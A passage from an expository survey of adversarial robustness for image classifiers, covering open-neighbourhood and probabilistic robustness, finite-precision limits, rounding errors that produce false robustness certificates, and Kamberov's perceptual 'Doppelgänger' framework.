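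This doesn't conflict with the impossibility on connected spaces, because "light" is not a globally robust behaviour here.

Giving up Countermodels is a smaller loss than it sounds. The principle still holds for "dark" itself, since an image of brightness 0.7 is robustly not dark. It fails only for the compound behaviour that Moore-closure introduced, and Hornischer's reason for believing it was the example of a clearly written 2, which involves an ordinary label. He argues that there is no reason to expect the principle to hold on this reading, because a model can be tricked into an open behaviour only at that behaviour's boundary, and the boundary of an open set never contains a non-empty open set.

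In a footnote he suggests that requiring trustworthy behaviours to form regular open sets would keep Countermodels and lose Moore-closure instead. A set is regular open if it equals the interior of its closure, where the closure adds every point that has members of the set arbitrarily near it. The set $[0,0.5)$ is regular open, since adding 0.5 and taking the interior gives back $[0,0.5)$. The set of all brightnesses except 0.5 is not, because its closure is the whole interval. The requirement rules out regions with pinholes and hairline cracks, but it still sets no minimum distance to another label.

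### Why ordinary networks pass

The main objection to open-neighbourhood robustness is that nearly every classifier in use satisfies it. A typical neural network computes a score for each label and returns the label with the highest score. The scores $s_1, \dots, s_k$ are continuous functions of the input. Suppose label $c$ has the top score at $x$, with a lead of

$$m = s_c(x) - \max_{j \neq c} s_j(x) > 0.$$

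By continuity, each score has some positive radius around $x$ within which it changes by less than $m/2$. There are finitely many scores, so the smallest of these radii is positive too. For any $x'$ within that radius and any other label $j$,

$$s_c(x') > s_c(x) - \tfrac{m}{2} \ge s_j(x) + \tfrac{m}{2} > s_j(x').$$

So $x'$ also gets the label $c$, and the network is robust at $x$. The proof doesn't depend on how the network was trained. It applies to every input without a tie for the top score, and the inputs with ties normally form a surface with no volume. Two scores could be equal throughout a region with positive volume, but if the classifier always breaks ties in the same order, the label is still constant inside that region.

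The ordinarily trained network on RobustBench scored zero under attack at 8/255. If we replace the fixed ball with "some open neighbourhood", its robust accuracy rises to its ordinary accuracy of 94.78 per cent, barring exact ties in the test set. The attack found a misclassified image close to practically every correctly classified one, but a smaller neighbourhood excludes the misclassified image.

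The adversarial examples also satisfy this definition. In the school bus example, the network labels the altered picture "ostrich". Unless "ostrich" is tied with another label, the network gives that same label to every image in some neighbourhood of the picture. The network is then robust at both the original and the altered picture, even though it labels them differently and people can hardly tell them apart. These results are consistent because the two neighbourhoods don't overlap.

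Hornischer makes the same objection with a network that outputs a probability $N(s)$ that image $s$ shows a stop sign, and answers "yes" when this exceeds 0.9. Because $N$ is continuous, the "yes" images form an open set, so every "yes" is robust, however badly the network was trained. He later says that every classifier is robust, which is slightly too strong. If the network gives both answers, some images with a probability of exactly 0.9 get the answer "no" and have "yes" images arbitrarily near them. The objection still stands, because these exceptions all lie on the boundary.

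An input can satisfy this definition even if the classifier's scores are not continuous. A decision tree's scores jump because it compares features with thresholds. But a finite tree divides the input space into finitely many boxes, and every input strictly inside a box satisfies the definition. Stored images take only finitely many values, so under the usual distances every classifier satisfies the definition on all of them. A classifier has to be very strange to fail widely. For example, a classifier that labels rational brightnesses "light" and irrational ones "dark" fails everywhere, because every open interval contains both kinds of number.

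This definition does not measure how far an input is from the other label. The one-pixel classifier fails to be robust at one brightness, while a classifier that divides the interval into 100 equal stripes, alternately dark and light, fails at 99. If all brightnesses are equally likely, both are still robust with probability 1. As a substitute for the missing distance, Hornischer mentions the average, over all inputs, of the largest radius within which the label stays constant. This average is 0.25 for the one-pixel classifier and about 0.0025 for the striped one. However, it again depends on the distance function and the encoding, and a few inputs with large radii can make up for many with tiny ones.

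Open-neighbourhood robustness is still useful as a necessary condition. An input that is robust at some positive radius has an open neighbourhood with a constant label, so an input without such a neighbourhood is not robust at any positive radius.

### Fewer open sets, or probabilities

The triviality proof requires the scores to be continuous in the chosen topology. Hornischer therefore considers replacing the usual open sets with ones that reflect which images look similar to people. He suggests that this topology would be coarser than the usual one, meaning that it would have only some of the usual open sets. He reasons that a small enough change in pixel values should never make an image look different, so a neighbourhood of similar-looking images should contain every image whose pixel values are close enough to the original's.

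With fewer open sets, robustness is harder to achieve. Suppose people cannot distinguish brightnesses from 0.45 to 0.55, and we keep only the open sets that contain all of these brightnesses or none of them. The largest such set inside the dark region is $[0, 0.45)$. Images from 0.45 up to 0.5 are still dark, but no longer robustly dark. Similarly, if every open set that contains the school bus picture also contains the altered version, the network is robust at neither picture, which is the result most people would want.

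Coarsening the topology cannot make a classifier robust at every input, because a connected space stays connected when it has fewer open sets. The brightness example also assumes that indistinguishable images come in separate blocks. This is doubtful, because the first and last images in a chain can look different even though each image looks the same as the next. Hornischer offers the idea tentatively and doesn't construct the topology.

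His other proposal replaces neighbourhoods with probabilities. Each input $s$ gets a probability distribution $M_s$ that favours inputs similar to $s$, such as a normal distribution centred on it, and the model robustly shows $\varphi$ at $s$ if

$$M_s(\text{inputs where the model shows } \varphi) > \tau$$

for a threshold $\tau$ such as 0.7. With a standard deviation of 0.05, the one-pixel classifier robustly answers "dark" up to a brightness of about 0.474. Close to the boundary too many of the sampled images are light, so this definition doesn't pass every classifier that has continuous scores.

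Probabilistic robustness violates Factivity. A classifier that answers "light" at the single brightness 0.3 and "dark" everywhere near it counts as robustly dark at 0.3. Hornischer shows that a weaker form of Factivity is enough for his theorem, so the four principles still can't all hold without a collapse. In his example with two possible inputs, Countermodels again fails. Two behaviours can also be robust separately but not together. If a fifth of the probability falls on inputs that lack one behaviour, and a different fifth on inputs that lack another, each behaviour has probability 0.8 and meets the threshold, but both together have probability 0.6 and don't.

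Hornischer calls the probabilistic version a promising start on a definition between fixed radii and open neighbourhoods. It again requires choosing two numbers, the spread of the distribution and the threshold $\tau$. It also measures resistance to random changes better than resistance to attack. With $\tau = 0.7$, an input passes even if 29 per cent of the probability around it falls on another label, and an attacker who searches would easily find a nearby input with that label.

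## What finite precision does to small radii, and what a minimum radius brings back

Hornischer objects that variable radii may shrink below anything a computer can represent. Ordinary image files can't represent changes smaller than 1/255, which is an eighth of the radius usually used for CIFAR-10.

### Balls that contain a single image

Colour values in an 8-bit image come in steps of 1/255, so two different stored images differ by at least 1/255 in some value. A ball of any smaller radius around a stored image therefore contains no other stored image, whether distance is measured by largest pixel change or by Euclidean distance. As a result, a classifier that gives each stored image a fixed, randomly chosen label is robust at radius 0.0039 around all of them.

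Larger balls fill up quickly. If every value of an image is at least $k$ steps away from 0 and from 255, each can take $2k+1$ values within a radius of $k/255$. For a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, the ball then contains

$$(2k+1)^{3072}$$

stored images. At 1/255 that is about $10^{1466}$, and at 8/255 it is $17^{3072}$, or about $10^{3780}$.

Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, define a fixed-size, fixed-precision space as one in which some fixed number of bits is enough to store any input, and there is a distance $\mu > 0$ such that two inputs closer than $\mu$ are identical. Arrays of 32-bit or 64-bit floating-point numbers and most image encodings qualify, but the set of all rational numbers in an interval does not. In any fixed-size, fixed-precision space, requiring robustness at a radius below $\mu$ places no constraint on a classifier,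 because no other input lies within that radius.

A larger ball can be hard to check even when it contains finitely many inputs. Marro and Lombardi prove that deciding whether a ball contains a differently labelled input is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which are built from sums, multiplications by constants and the function $\max(x, 0)$. The proof uses finite precision to keep an adversarial example short enough to write down and verify. Deciding whether any permitted choice of weights makes a network robust at a single given input is harder still, unless a widely believed conjecture is false. Without a restriction on the weights, the answer would always be yes, because setting them all to zero gives a constant classifier. Both results concern the worst case, so particular networks may be easier.

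### Gaps between floating-point numbers

Programs usually convert stored values to 32-bit floating-point numbers before classifying an image. This format keeps 24 significant binary digits, so larger numbers have wider gaps between them. From 0.5 to 1, neighbouring numbers are $2^{-24}$ apart, or about $6 \times 10^{-8}$. One step of an 8-bit image spans about 65,800 of these gaps.

A radius can be too small to reach any other 32-bit number from one brightness but large enough from another. For example, the 32-bit number nearest to 0.9 has no others within $10^{-8}$ of it, while the one nearest to 0.01 has 20.

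Radii of this size are far smaller than the changes a picture undergoes before any classifier sees it. Rounding a brightness to the nearest of 256 values can move it by 1/510, about 33,000 times the gap just below 1. The light also fluctuates, so if a sensor pixel collects $N$ electrons on average, the count has a standard deviation of about $\sqrt{N}$. For a pixel that is full at 10,000 electrons and half full in a given scene, the standard deviation is about 71 electrons, or 0.7 per cent of the full range, which is 1.8 steps of an 8-bit image. Robustness at a radius of $10^{-7}$ therefore does not guarantee that a second photograph of the same scene will get the same label.

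### From an empty requirement to an impossible one

If a fixed-radius requirement covers every stored image, every classifier meets it when the radius is below 1/255. At 1/255 or more, only constant classifiers do, because chains of stored images, with each step inside the radius, link any two pictures. If distance is measured by the largest pixel change, all values can move together, so 255 steps are enough. With Euclidean distance and a radius of 1/255, only one value can move at a time, so a chain from black to white takes 783,360 steps.

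The share of images that fail changes more gradually. For example, if images have one pixel with 256 possible values, and a classifier labels 0 to 127 "dark" and the rest "light", only the values 127 and 128 fail at a radius of 1/255. At 8/255, 16 of the 256 values fail.

With many pixels the share can grow much faster. Dai and Gifford (2021), in *Image classifiers can not be made robust to small perturbations*, prove bounds for all images with $n \times n$ pixels, $h$ colour channels and a finite number of bits per value. They call a class interesting if it is not empty and contains at most half of all such images. For any $c > 0$, fewer than a share $2e^{-2c^2}$ of the images in an interesting class keep their label when an attacker may change

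$$2 + c\,n\sqrt{h}$$

colour values by any amount. The proof links two images whenever they differ in a single value, and uses the fact that any set of at most half the images grows quickly when one adds its neighbours, then their neighbours, and so on.

For CIFAR-10's format, $n\sqrt h$ is about 55. Setting the share to 1 per cent gives $c \approx 1.63$, so changing at most 92 of the 3,072 values can relabel more than 99 per cent of any interesting class. Dai and Gifford also show that the bound has the right order of magnitude, using a classifier that compares an image's total brightness with half the maximum. At least half of this classifier's dark class withstands any change to 4 values, while by the general bound no classifier can make half of an interesting class withstand any change to 48.

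More bits per value do not help. For Euclidean distance, Dai and Gifford's other bound is

$$c + \frac{2n\sqrt h}{2^b},$$

where $b$ is the number of bits and the share still robust at this distance is below $2e^{-c^2/2}$. At 8 bits, a change of Euclidean length 3.7 relabels more than 99 per cent of an interesting class. With finer values the second term vanishes and the figure falls to about 3.3, however many pixels the image has. The theorems cover distances of this family only up to any finite exponent, so they give no useful bound for largest pixel change, the distance behind the 8/255 budget.

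Dai and Gifford point out that their bounds also apply to people. If someone labels images on a screen and leaves those that look like static unlabelled, the labelled images form an interesting class, so small changes must turn nearly all of them into unlabelled ones. But this count weights every possible image equally, so it doesn't measure how many photographs are fragile.

### Three ways to impose a minimum

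The obvious fix is to let the radius vary but keep it no smaller than a minimum $r_0$ that is large enough to matter. The effect depends on where this minimum applies.

If every input has a radius of at least $r_0$, then $r_0$ is a valid radius for all of them, and the chain proof again shows that only constant classifiers are robust. For stored 8-bit images, any minimum radius of 1/255 or more has this effect.

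**At chosen inputs.** The lemma from Leino and colleagues applies, so chosen inputs with different labels must be more than $2r_0$ apart.

The condition is slightly different for stored images, because the midpoint of two stored images may not be one itself. Two balls of radius $k/255$ share a stored image exactly when their centres differ by at most $2k$ steps in every value. The classes must therefore be at least $2k+1$ steps apart, which is 17 steps for a minimum radius of 8/255. The closest differently labelled CIFAR-10 training images that Yang and colleagues found are 54 steps apart, which allows a minimum of up to 26/255. Their figure for SVHN is 24 steps, which allows up to 11/255.

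Adding a minimum to radii that already fit the data achieves less than one might hope. Let $\rho(x)$ be the distance from $x$ to the nearest data point with another label, and require the radius

$$\max\big(r_0,\ \tfrac12\rho(x)\big).$$

The minimum changes the required radius at $x$ only if $\rho(x) < 2r_0$. Some data point with another label is then less than $2r_0$ from $x$, and by the lemma the two can't both have a radius of $r_0$. So whenever the minimum changes a radius, no classifier with the right labels can meet the requirement. This happens for Chowdhury and Urner's four points with any minimum above 0.1. If the required radius is a smaller fraction of $\rho(x)$ than one half, a minimum can raise it to as much as $\rho(x)/2$ without causing a conflict.

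**As a pass mark.** One can also leave each input its own radius, measure it, and count the inputs whose radius exceeds $r_0$. Zhao uses this comparison to define robustness at a point. For a linear classifier with two labels, weights $w$ and constant $b$, the radius under largest pixel change is

$$\frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\sum_i |w_i|}.$$

If a classifier compares the average of an image's values with 0.5, the image's radius is the distance between that average and 0.5. An image with an average of 0.52 has a radius of 0.02, so it fails a test that requires a radius of at least 8/255 (about 0.031).

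Robust accuracy at $r_0$ is the share of test inputs that pass and have the right label. On stored images the match is exact, because the nearest differently labelled image lies at a definite distance, and the ball contains no other labels exactly when that distance exceeds $r_0$. A pass mark doesn't force the classifier to be constant, since a classifier can be useful without scoring 100 per cent. But an image just below the mark fails just as one on the boundary does, and the result is again the fixed-radius score that variable radii were meant to replace.

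### When one radius already serves every input

Requiring some positive minimum radius, without specifying its size, often adds no further restriction. Let $K$ be a closed and bounded set of inputs in $n$-dimensional space, and suppose every $x$ in $K$ has its own radius $r(x) > 0$ within which the label is constant. Then a single positive radius works for all of $K$.

To prove this, suppose that no single radius works. For every $m = 1, 2, 3, \dots$ the radius $1/m$ then fails somewhere, so there are inputs $x_m$ in $K$ and $x'_m$ with

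$$d(x_m, x'_m) \le \tfrac1m \quad\text{and}\quad f(x_m) \ne f(x'_m).$$

Because $K$ is closed and bounded, some subsequence of the $x_m$ converges to a point $z$ in $K$. The matching $x'_m$ also converge to $z$, since their distance from the $x_m$ shrinks to zero. Far enough along the subsequence, both inputs are within $r(z)$ of $z$, so both have the same label as $z$. This contradicts $f(x_m) \neq f(x'_m)$.

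On the full cube of possible images, the result gives another proof that a classifier robust under variable radii must give every image the same label. If every input has its own radius, then a single radius works for all inputs, and chains of steps within that radius link every pair of images.

Variable radii can still be weaker than a fixed radius if the set is not closed, as with the one-pixel classifier with a hole at 0.5, or if it is unbounded. For the unbounded case, suppose a sensor can read any whole number $n$ from 2 upward, labelled A, or $n + 1/n$, labelled B. Every reading has a positive radius, but the gap between $n$ and $n + 1/n$ shrinks to zero as $n$ grows, so no single radius works for all of them.

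On a closed and bounded set, radii can still differ greatly. The theorem gives no size for the common radius, which for stored images may be below 1/255 and therefore useless.

### False certificates

Rounding also affects the calculations that people use to prove a radius. Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, attacked several such proofs. For a linear classifier, the Euclidean distance to the boundary is

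$$R = \frac{|w^\top x + b|}{\|w\|_2},$$

and a computer may round the result up. The attack moves the input by the computed radius in the direction of the boundary, then tries many nearby floating-point inputs until one changes the label. For neural networks, the researchers first found a misclassified image and then asked a verifier to certify a radius equal to its distance from the original. Every such certificate is false.

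| What Jin and colleagues attacked | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Random linear classifiers | about 50% |
| Linear classifiers for pairs of MNIST digits | up to 23.24% |
| Very small network, certified with β-CROWN | 2.6% |
| Network with 100 hidden units, certified with an optimisation solver | 15.83% |
| Network with randomised smoothing | up to 21.11% |

These rates count an attack as successful if the computed length of the change is within the computed radius, but that length is also subject to rounding. When the researchers required a guaranteed upper bound on the true length to be within the radius, the success rate fell to about 5 per cent for random linear classifiers and at most 0.16 per cent for the digit classifiers. They did not apply this stricter test to neural networks. The figure for randomised smoothing, which estimates a radius from random samples, probably reflects sampling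 error as well as rounding, because it fell to 4.79 per cent when the number of samples rose from 100 to 10,000.

Most of these violations are tiny. In one example, with pixel values from 0 to 255, the certified radius was 333.6087764918925 and the successful change had a length of 333.6087764918924. Subtracting the same constant from every radius would not suit every classifier, because Jin and colleagues show that the rounding error can reach about 1,000. They get this figure from a linear classifier with extreme numbers, for which the formula gives a radius above $10^{16}$, so the error is less than one part in a trillion.

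For their own repair, Jin and colleagues use interval arithmetic. The program replaces each number with a lower and an upper bound, rounds the lower bound down and the upper bound up at every operation, and reports the lower bound on the radius. On random linear classifiers, this cut the attack's success rate to zero. They left neural networks to later work.

Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, had already attacked MIPVerify, a verifier meant to settle every case exactly. They darkened an image until MIPVerify only just certified it. The correct label then had a tiny lead at the worst point in the ball, and random changes of about $10^{-7}$ could be enough to reverse it. Such images exist for any continuous network that is robust at one input and gives another label elsewhere, because the worst-case lead falls continuously from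 positive to negative between the two inputs and must pass through values smaller than the rounding error. Jia and Rinard recommend modelling the rounding or using networks that compute with whole numbers.

Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, helps distinguish accidental errors from deliberate ones. Murray tested a formally verified certifier that calculates in exact fractions and assumes that the network does too. It certifies a radius $\varepsilon$ if the top score's lead exceeds $L\varepsilon$, where $L$ bounds how fast the lead can change. Murray found false certificates on all three networks tested, at radii close in size to the gaps between floating-point numbers.

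| Number format | Gap just below 1 | Radii of the false certificates Murray found |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit | $5 \times 10^{-4}$ | $4 \times 10^{-4}$ to $9 \times 10^{-3}$ |
| 32-bit | $6 \times 10^{-8}$ | $4 \times 10^{-8}$ to $2 \times 10^{-6}$ |
| 64-bit | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ | $1 \times 10^{-16}$ to $5 \times 10^{-15}$ |

He then searched for false certificates on ordinary 8-bit test images at the usual Euclidean radii, from 0.141 to 0.3, with the networks running at 32 bits. He found none. The search was not exhaustive, but it suggests that rounding rarely matters at those radii in a normally trained network.

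Someone who controls the weights can change that. Murray added a million to every value in the last hidden layer of an MNIST network and subtracted the effect at the output. In exact arithmetic this barely alters the network. But 32-bit numbers near a million are 1/16 apart, so rounding erases the small differences that decide the label. The altered network was still 98.33 per cent accurate, and the certifier approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. For 24 of the approved images, Murray found a differently labelled image within that radius. The same method produced 370 false certificates on CIFAR-10, or 7.9 per cent of those issued.

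Voráček and Hein (2022) give a starker example in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*. Randomised smoothing adds random noise to an input many times, takes the majority label, and derives a certified radius from the size of the majority. The classifier in their example subtracts 210/255 from its input, adds it back, and outputs 1 if rounding has left the input unchanged. Noisy copies of 210/255 pass this test almost every time, so smoothing assigns it label 1 with a certified radius of 1.26. Noisy copies of the input 0 pass only 46 per cent of the time, so its smoothed label is 0. The certificate is therefore wrong, because the two inputs are only 0.82 apart. Voráček and Hein fix this by rounding the noisy inputs to 8-bit steps and drawing the rounded noise directly from random whole numbers. This reduces the certified radius to 0.6 and adds almost no time per image.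 On the ordinary networks they tested, the old and new methods gave nearly identical results.

An error in computing $L$ can be just as serious. *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)* (2025) describes a network with one input $x$ and the scores $tx$ and $-tx$, where $t$ is tiny. The label changes at $x = 0$, but because of rounding, the certification program of Leino and colleagues computed $L = 0$, so any positive lead would be enough to certify any radius. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) found that none of the verifiers they tested was reliable for networks as computers actually run them.

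Murray's remedy is to require, in outline,

$$\text{lead} > L\varepsilon + E,$$

where $E$ bounds the rounding error across the whole ball. As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, $L\varepsilon$ tends to zero but the allowance for rounding does not. An input very close to the decision boundary may therefore have a positive radius in exact arithmetic that this check can't certify at any size.

### A minimum radius from measured noise

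An engineer can answer that a minimum radius need not be arbitrary. She can photograph a still scene many times, measure how much the values vary, and require the label not to depend on which photograph the system receives. If all 3,072 values from the sensor described above vary independently and normally with a standard deviation of 1.8 steps, a ball of radius 8/255 around the average picture contains about 97 per cent of the photographs.

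Measured noise is a good reason to prefer one minimum radius to another, but it doesn't remove the impossibility. A series of scenes can change gradually from a cat to a dog, with each scene so similar to the next that both could produce the same photograph. If the label must be the same for every photograph a scene could produce, the whole series gets one label. A minimum based on measured noise therefore has to serve as a pass mark or apply only at chosen inputs. Noise also varies with how full a pixel is, so it doesn't give a single radius. On the same sensor, the standard deviation is 0.8 steps for a pixel at a tenth of its capacity and about 2.5 steps for a nearly full one.

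Noise also differs from an attack in direction. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (2015) defines robustness to random noise separately from robustness to the worst possible change, and the first is always at least as large as the second. For the classifier that averages 3,072 values, independent noise with a standard deviation of one step moves the average by only about 1/55 of a step, because most of it cancels. An attacker who shifts every value by one step in the same direction moves the average by a full step. An image whose average is a fifth of a step from the threshold is therefore practically immune to the noise, but it fails a test that requires a worst-case radius of one step.

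When changes are accidental, measured sensor noise fits Hornischer's probabilistic definition better than a definition based on a ball, because the measurement gives the spread of the changes and leaves only the threshold probability to choose. Measured noise doesn't limit deliberate changes, since an attacker can alter an image by more than the sensor does.

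## Neighbourhoods taken from perception or from stated requirements

Sensor noise can be used to set a radius, but the distance measure may still be wrong. In Jacobsen and colleagues' tennis ball example, any Euclidean radius large enough to include the harmless noise also includes a change that turns the ball into a strawberry. Some researchers therefore define nearness by what people can tell apart, or by a stated list of inputs that the classifier must treat alike, instead of by pixel values.

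### The classifier's features and a person's

In *A Theoretical Framework for Robustness of (Deep) Classifiers against Adversarial Examples*, Beilun Wang, Ji Gao and Yanjun Qi (2016) compare two ways of measuring how much inputs differ. The classifier turns an input $x$ into features $g_1(x)$, and a person judging the same input uses features $g_2(x)$. Each set of features gives a distance between inputs:

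$$d'_1(x,x') = d_1(g_1(x), g_1(x')), \qquad d'_2(x,x') = d_2(g_2(x), g_2(x')).$$

Two inputs can be at distance zero if they differ only in something the features leave out. For example, a spammer might add words to an email in a font too small to see. The reader's distance between the old and new emails is zero, but a classifier that counts words may give them different labels. Every open set in the reader's topology that contains one email also contains the other, so such a classifier is not even open-neighbourhood robust at either email. Continuous scores no longer guarantee open-neighbourhood robustness, and Hornischer hoped that a topology based on human similarity would remove this guarantee.

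Wang, Gao and Qi call a classifier strong-robust if two inputs that are within a fixed distance $\delta_2$ of each other by the person's measure, and belong to the same true class, get the same label with probability above $1-\eta$. Their main theorem covers classifiers that are continuous almost everywhere, meaning that every input outside a set of probability zero has some radius within which the label is constant. They prove that such a classifier is strong-robust if and only if its topology is finer than the person's, that is, if it has all the open sets of the person's topology and possibly more.

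This is the wrong way round. The condition they write under the theorem is

$$d'_2(x,x') < \delta_2 \;\Longrightarrow\; d'_1(x,x') < \delta_1,$$

so inputs that are near for the person must also be near for the classifier. If some $\delta_2$ achieves this for every $\delta_1$, each of the classifier's open sets is open for the person too, and the person's topology is the finer one. In the email example, a classifier that uses everything the reader sees and also counts the hidden words has the finer topology, so the theorem as worded would declare it robust. The paper's own corollary says the opposite, that a single unnecessary feature ruins strong-robustness. The proof of the corollary uses "finer" in the reverse of the sense the paper defines.

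The proof of the theorem also replaces a radius for each input with one radius for all. Continuity almost everywhere lets $\delta_1$ depend on $x$, but the paper infers that a single $\delta_1$ satisfies

$$\Pr\big(f_1(x) \ne f_1(x') \,\big|\, d'_1(x,x') < \delta_1\big) = 0.$$

The one-pixel classifier with its threshold at 0.5 is a counterexample. It is continuous almost everywhere, but two randomly drawn brightnesses less than $\delta_1 = 0.1$ apart have different labels one time in 19. A smaller $\delta_1$ makes this rarer but not impossible.

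The "only if" half has a separate problem. Wang, Gao and Qi acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that a constant classifier is strong-robust whatever features it computes, so robustness can't require any particular relation between the two topologies.

A weaker result holds if every set that is open under the classifier's distance is also open under the person's. Suppose the label is constant on some open ball around $x$ in the classifier's distance. That ball is also open under the person's distance, so it contains a ball around $x$ in the person's distance, and the label is constant there too. Open-neighbourhood robustness therefore carries over from the classifier's distance to the person's, but the argument does not show how large the person's radius is.

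Nobody has a formula for $g_2$ when the person is looking at photographs. Wang, Gao and Qi approximate it with the largest pixel change in their experiments, and a distance learned from human judgements would be another approximation. In some other tasks, the true class can be checked automatically. For example, researchers test whether an altered PDF file is still malicious by opening it in a virtual machine and recording what it does, such as which network calls it makes. This test is too slow to replace the classifier, and it shows only whether the true class has changed, not how near two files are.

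### Inputs that a person cannot tell apart

Kamberov (2024), in *Golyadkin's Torment*, defines nearness without a distance, using only whether a person can tell two inputs apart. Following Timothy Williamson, he calls two inputs indiscriminable to a subject at a given time if the subject cannot then activate the knowledge that they are distinct. The relation, written $x \approx y$ here, depends on the subject and the context. It is a tolerance relation, meaning that every input is indiscriminable from itself and $x \approx y$ implies $y \approx x$, but $x \approx y$ and $y \approx z$ do not guarantee $x \approx z$.

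The neighbourhood of $x$ is the set $D(x)$ of all inputs indiscriminable from it. Kamberov calls the other members of this set the Doppelgängers of $x$. A Doppelgänger is adversarial if the classifier labels it differently from $x$. *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* (2025), a conference paper based on the earlier report, shows two pictures of a cat that most people can't tell apart. The network MobileNetV2 labels one "Persian" and the other "tabby". Kamberov contrasts them with a picture of a Labrador that is labelled "Weimaraner" after a standard attack adds visible noise. The altered picture is an adversarial example in the usual sense, but not a Doppelgänger of the original.

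Kamberov calls a classifier regular if it has no adversarial Doppelgängers. By the chain argument, if chains of indiscriminable steps link the inputs into $p$ separate groups, a regular classifier that uses all $m$ of its labels exists exactly when $m \le p$. With four groups and two labels, there are seven ways to divide the groups between the labels, not counting swaps of the label names. If chains link all the inputs, only a constant classifier is regular, so robust training cannot produce a regular classifier that uses more than one label. Kamberov says that the classification problem is not well defined in this case.

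He also uses features to limit how many labels a classifier can use without having adversarial Doppelgängers. Suppose there is a finite list of features such that two inputs are indiscriminable exactly when they share at least one. If a classifier uses more labels than there are features on the list, at least one pair of inputs with different labels must share a feature, and that pair are adversarial Doppelgängers.

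The relation also gives a distance from $x$ to $y$, which is the number of steps in the shortest chain between them, or infinity if there is no chain. The Doppelgängers of $x$ are exactly the inputs one step away, so a regular classifier is one that is robust at a fixed radius of 1 under this distance. Kamberov changes what counts as near but keeps a single radius for every input, so the impossibility result for fixed radii also applies to his definition.

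### Forty-nine steps from 1 to 100

Weber's law, from nineteenth-century experiments on perception, states that the smallest noticeable change in a stimulus is a constant fraction of the stimulus's intensity. If the fraction is 0.1, people cannot tell two positive intensities apart when the larger is less than 1.1 times the smaller.

Start at intensity 1 and multiply repeatedly by $100^{1/49}$, which is about 1.0985:

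$$1,\quad 1.099,\quad 1.207,\quad \dots,\quad 91.0,\quad 100.$$

Nobody can tell any of these intensities from the next, and 49 steps lead from 1 to 100. With 48 steps, each step would multiply the intensity by 1.1007, which is just enough to notice. A classifier that gives the same label to any two intensities that nobody can tell apart must therefore give 1 and 100 the same label. The same argument applies to any two intensities in between, so the classifier must give the whole range one label.

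In ordinary distance, the Weber neighbourhoods are not all the same size. The one around 1 reaches up to 1.1, and the one around 50 runs from 45.5 to 55. On a logarithmic scale, however, they all have the same radius:

$$x \approx y \quad\text{exactly when}\quad |\ln x - \ln y| < \ln 1.1 \approx 0.095.$$

Letting the radius grow with the intensity therefore doesn't prevent the chain, but it does affect how useful a certificate is. A certified radius of 0.1 in ordinary distance covers every intensity that a person would confuse with 1, but only about 2 per cent of the range they would confuse with 50.

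The relation can also be used to measure how robust a classifier is, not just whether it is robust. A classifier that labels intensities from 10 upwards "strong" and the rest "weak" has adversarial Doppelgängers between 9.09 and 11. If intensities are evenly spread on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 100, 4.1 per cent of them fall in that band, so an attacker limited to unnoticeable changes can change the label of at most that share.

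The supplement to *Doppelgängers and Adversarial Vulnerability* includes two cases in which a regular classifier with more than one label exists. One extends Weber's law to negative numbers. Each step in a chain multiplies by a positive factor, so a chain that starts at a positive number never reaches zero or a negative number. A classifier that separates the negative numbers from the rest is therefore regular. But this assumes that the subject can tell zero from every positive intensity, however faint, and Weber's law breaks down for very weak stimuli.

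The other case is an interval with a cut at some point $b$. By assumption, the subject can tell every intensity up to $b$ from every intensity above it, however close together they are, and Weber's law holds on each side. The only regular two-label classifier then changes its label at $b$. A task in which one class changes gradually into the other has no such cut.

### Accuracy and Doppelgängers

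If a regular classifier does exist, we can take its labels as the true ones and ask how accurate another classifier has to be before it becomes regular too. Kamberov's answer depends on the largest ratio between the probability of a class and the probability of a neighbourhood inside it:

$$\bar{k} = \sup_x \frac{\Pr(\text{true class of } x)}{\Pr(D(x))}.$$

Suppose there are two equally likely classes and every neighbourhood contains at least 1 per cent of the inputs. Then $\bar{k}$ is at most 50. If the classifier labels more than $1 - 1/\bar{k}$, here 98 per cent, of each class correctly, every input it gets wrong is an adversarial Doppelgänger. If all the Doppelgängers of a misclassified input $x$ shared its wrong label, the classifier would be wrong on at least 1 per cent of all inputs, which is 2 per cent of the class. It is wrong on less than that, so some Doppelgänger of $x$ has a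 different label.

Kamberov calls such classifiers hypersensitive. He concludes that they have no trade-off between accuracy and robustness, because removing all their adversarial Doppelgängers means removing all their errors. Removing all their errors also removes all their adversarial Doppelgängers, since a classifier with no errors agrees with the regular one everywhere.

The condition is hard to satisfy with photographs. If the pictures that nobody can tell apart from a given photograph make up a billionth of all pictures, and its class makes up a tenth, the classifier could misclassify at most one in a hundred million pictures in each class. The theorem also doesn't apply to the Weber range from 1 to 100, where no regular classifier with two labels exists.

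When neighbourhoods can be arbitrarily improbable, better accuracy can come with more adversarial Doppelgängers. In one of Kamberov's examples, the inputs follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/2, and the true classes are the negative and the non-negative numbers. The classifier's threshold is a positive number instead of 0. With a Weber fraction of 0.1 and a threshold of 1.5, the classifier mislabels 48 per cent of inputs, and 1.0 per cent of inputs are both mislabelled and have a differently labelled Doppelgänger. Moving the threshold to 0.74 cuts the errors to 35 per cent but raises the second figure to 2.3 per cent. At 0.1, the figures fall to 5.6 and 0.5 per cent. Training that moves the threshold steadily towards 0 would therefore make the classifier more vulnerable at first and less vulnerable later.

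### How a topology loses the scale

Kamberov builds a topology from the neighbourhoods $D(x)$ by adding their finite intersections and all unions of those, and calls it the perceptual topology. On the positive numbers, this topology contains no information about how much a person can notice.

With a Weber fraction of 0.1, the neighbourhood of 10.989 runs from 9.99 to 12.09, and the neighbourhood of 9.1 runs from 8.27 to 10.01. Their intersection runs from 9.99 to 10.01, so it is an open set around 10 that excludes 10.5, although nobody can tell 10 from 10.5. The same method produces any short interval. If $p < q < 1.21p$, then

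$$(p,\ 1.21p)\ \cap\ (q/1.21,\ q) = (p, q).$$

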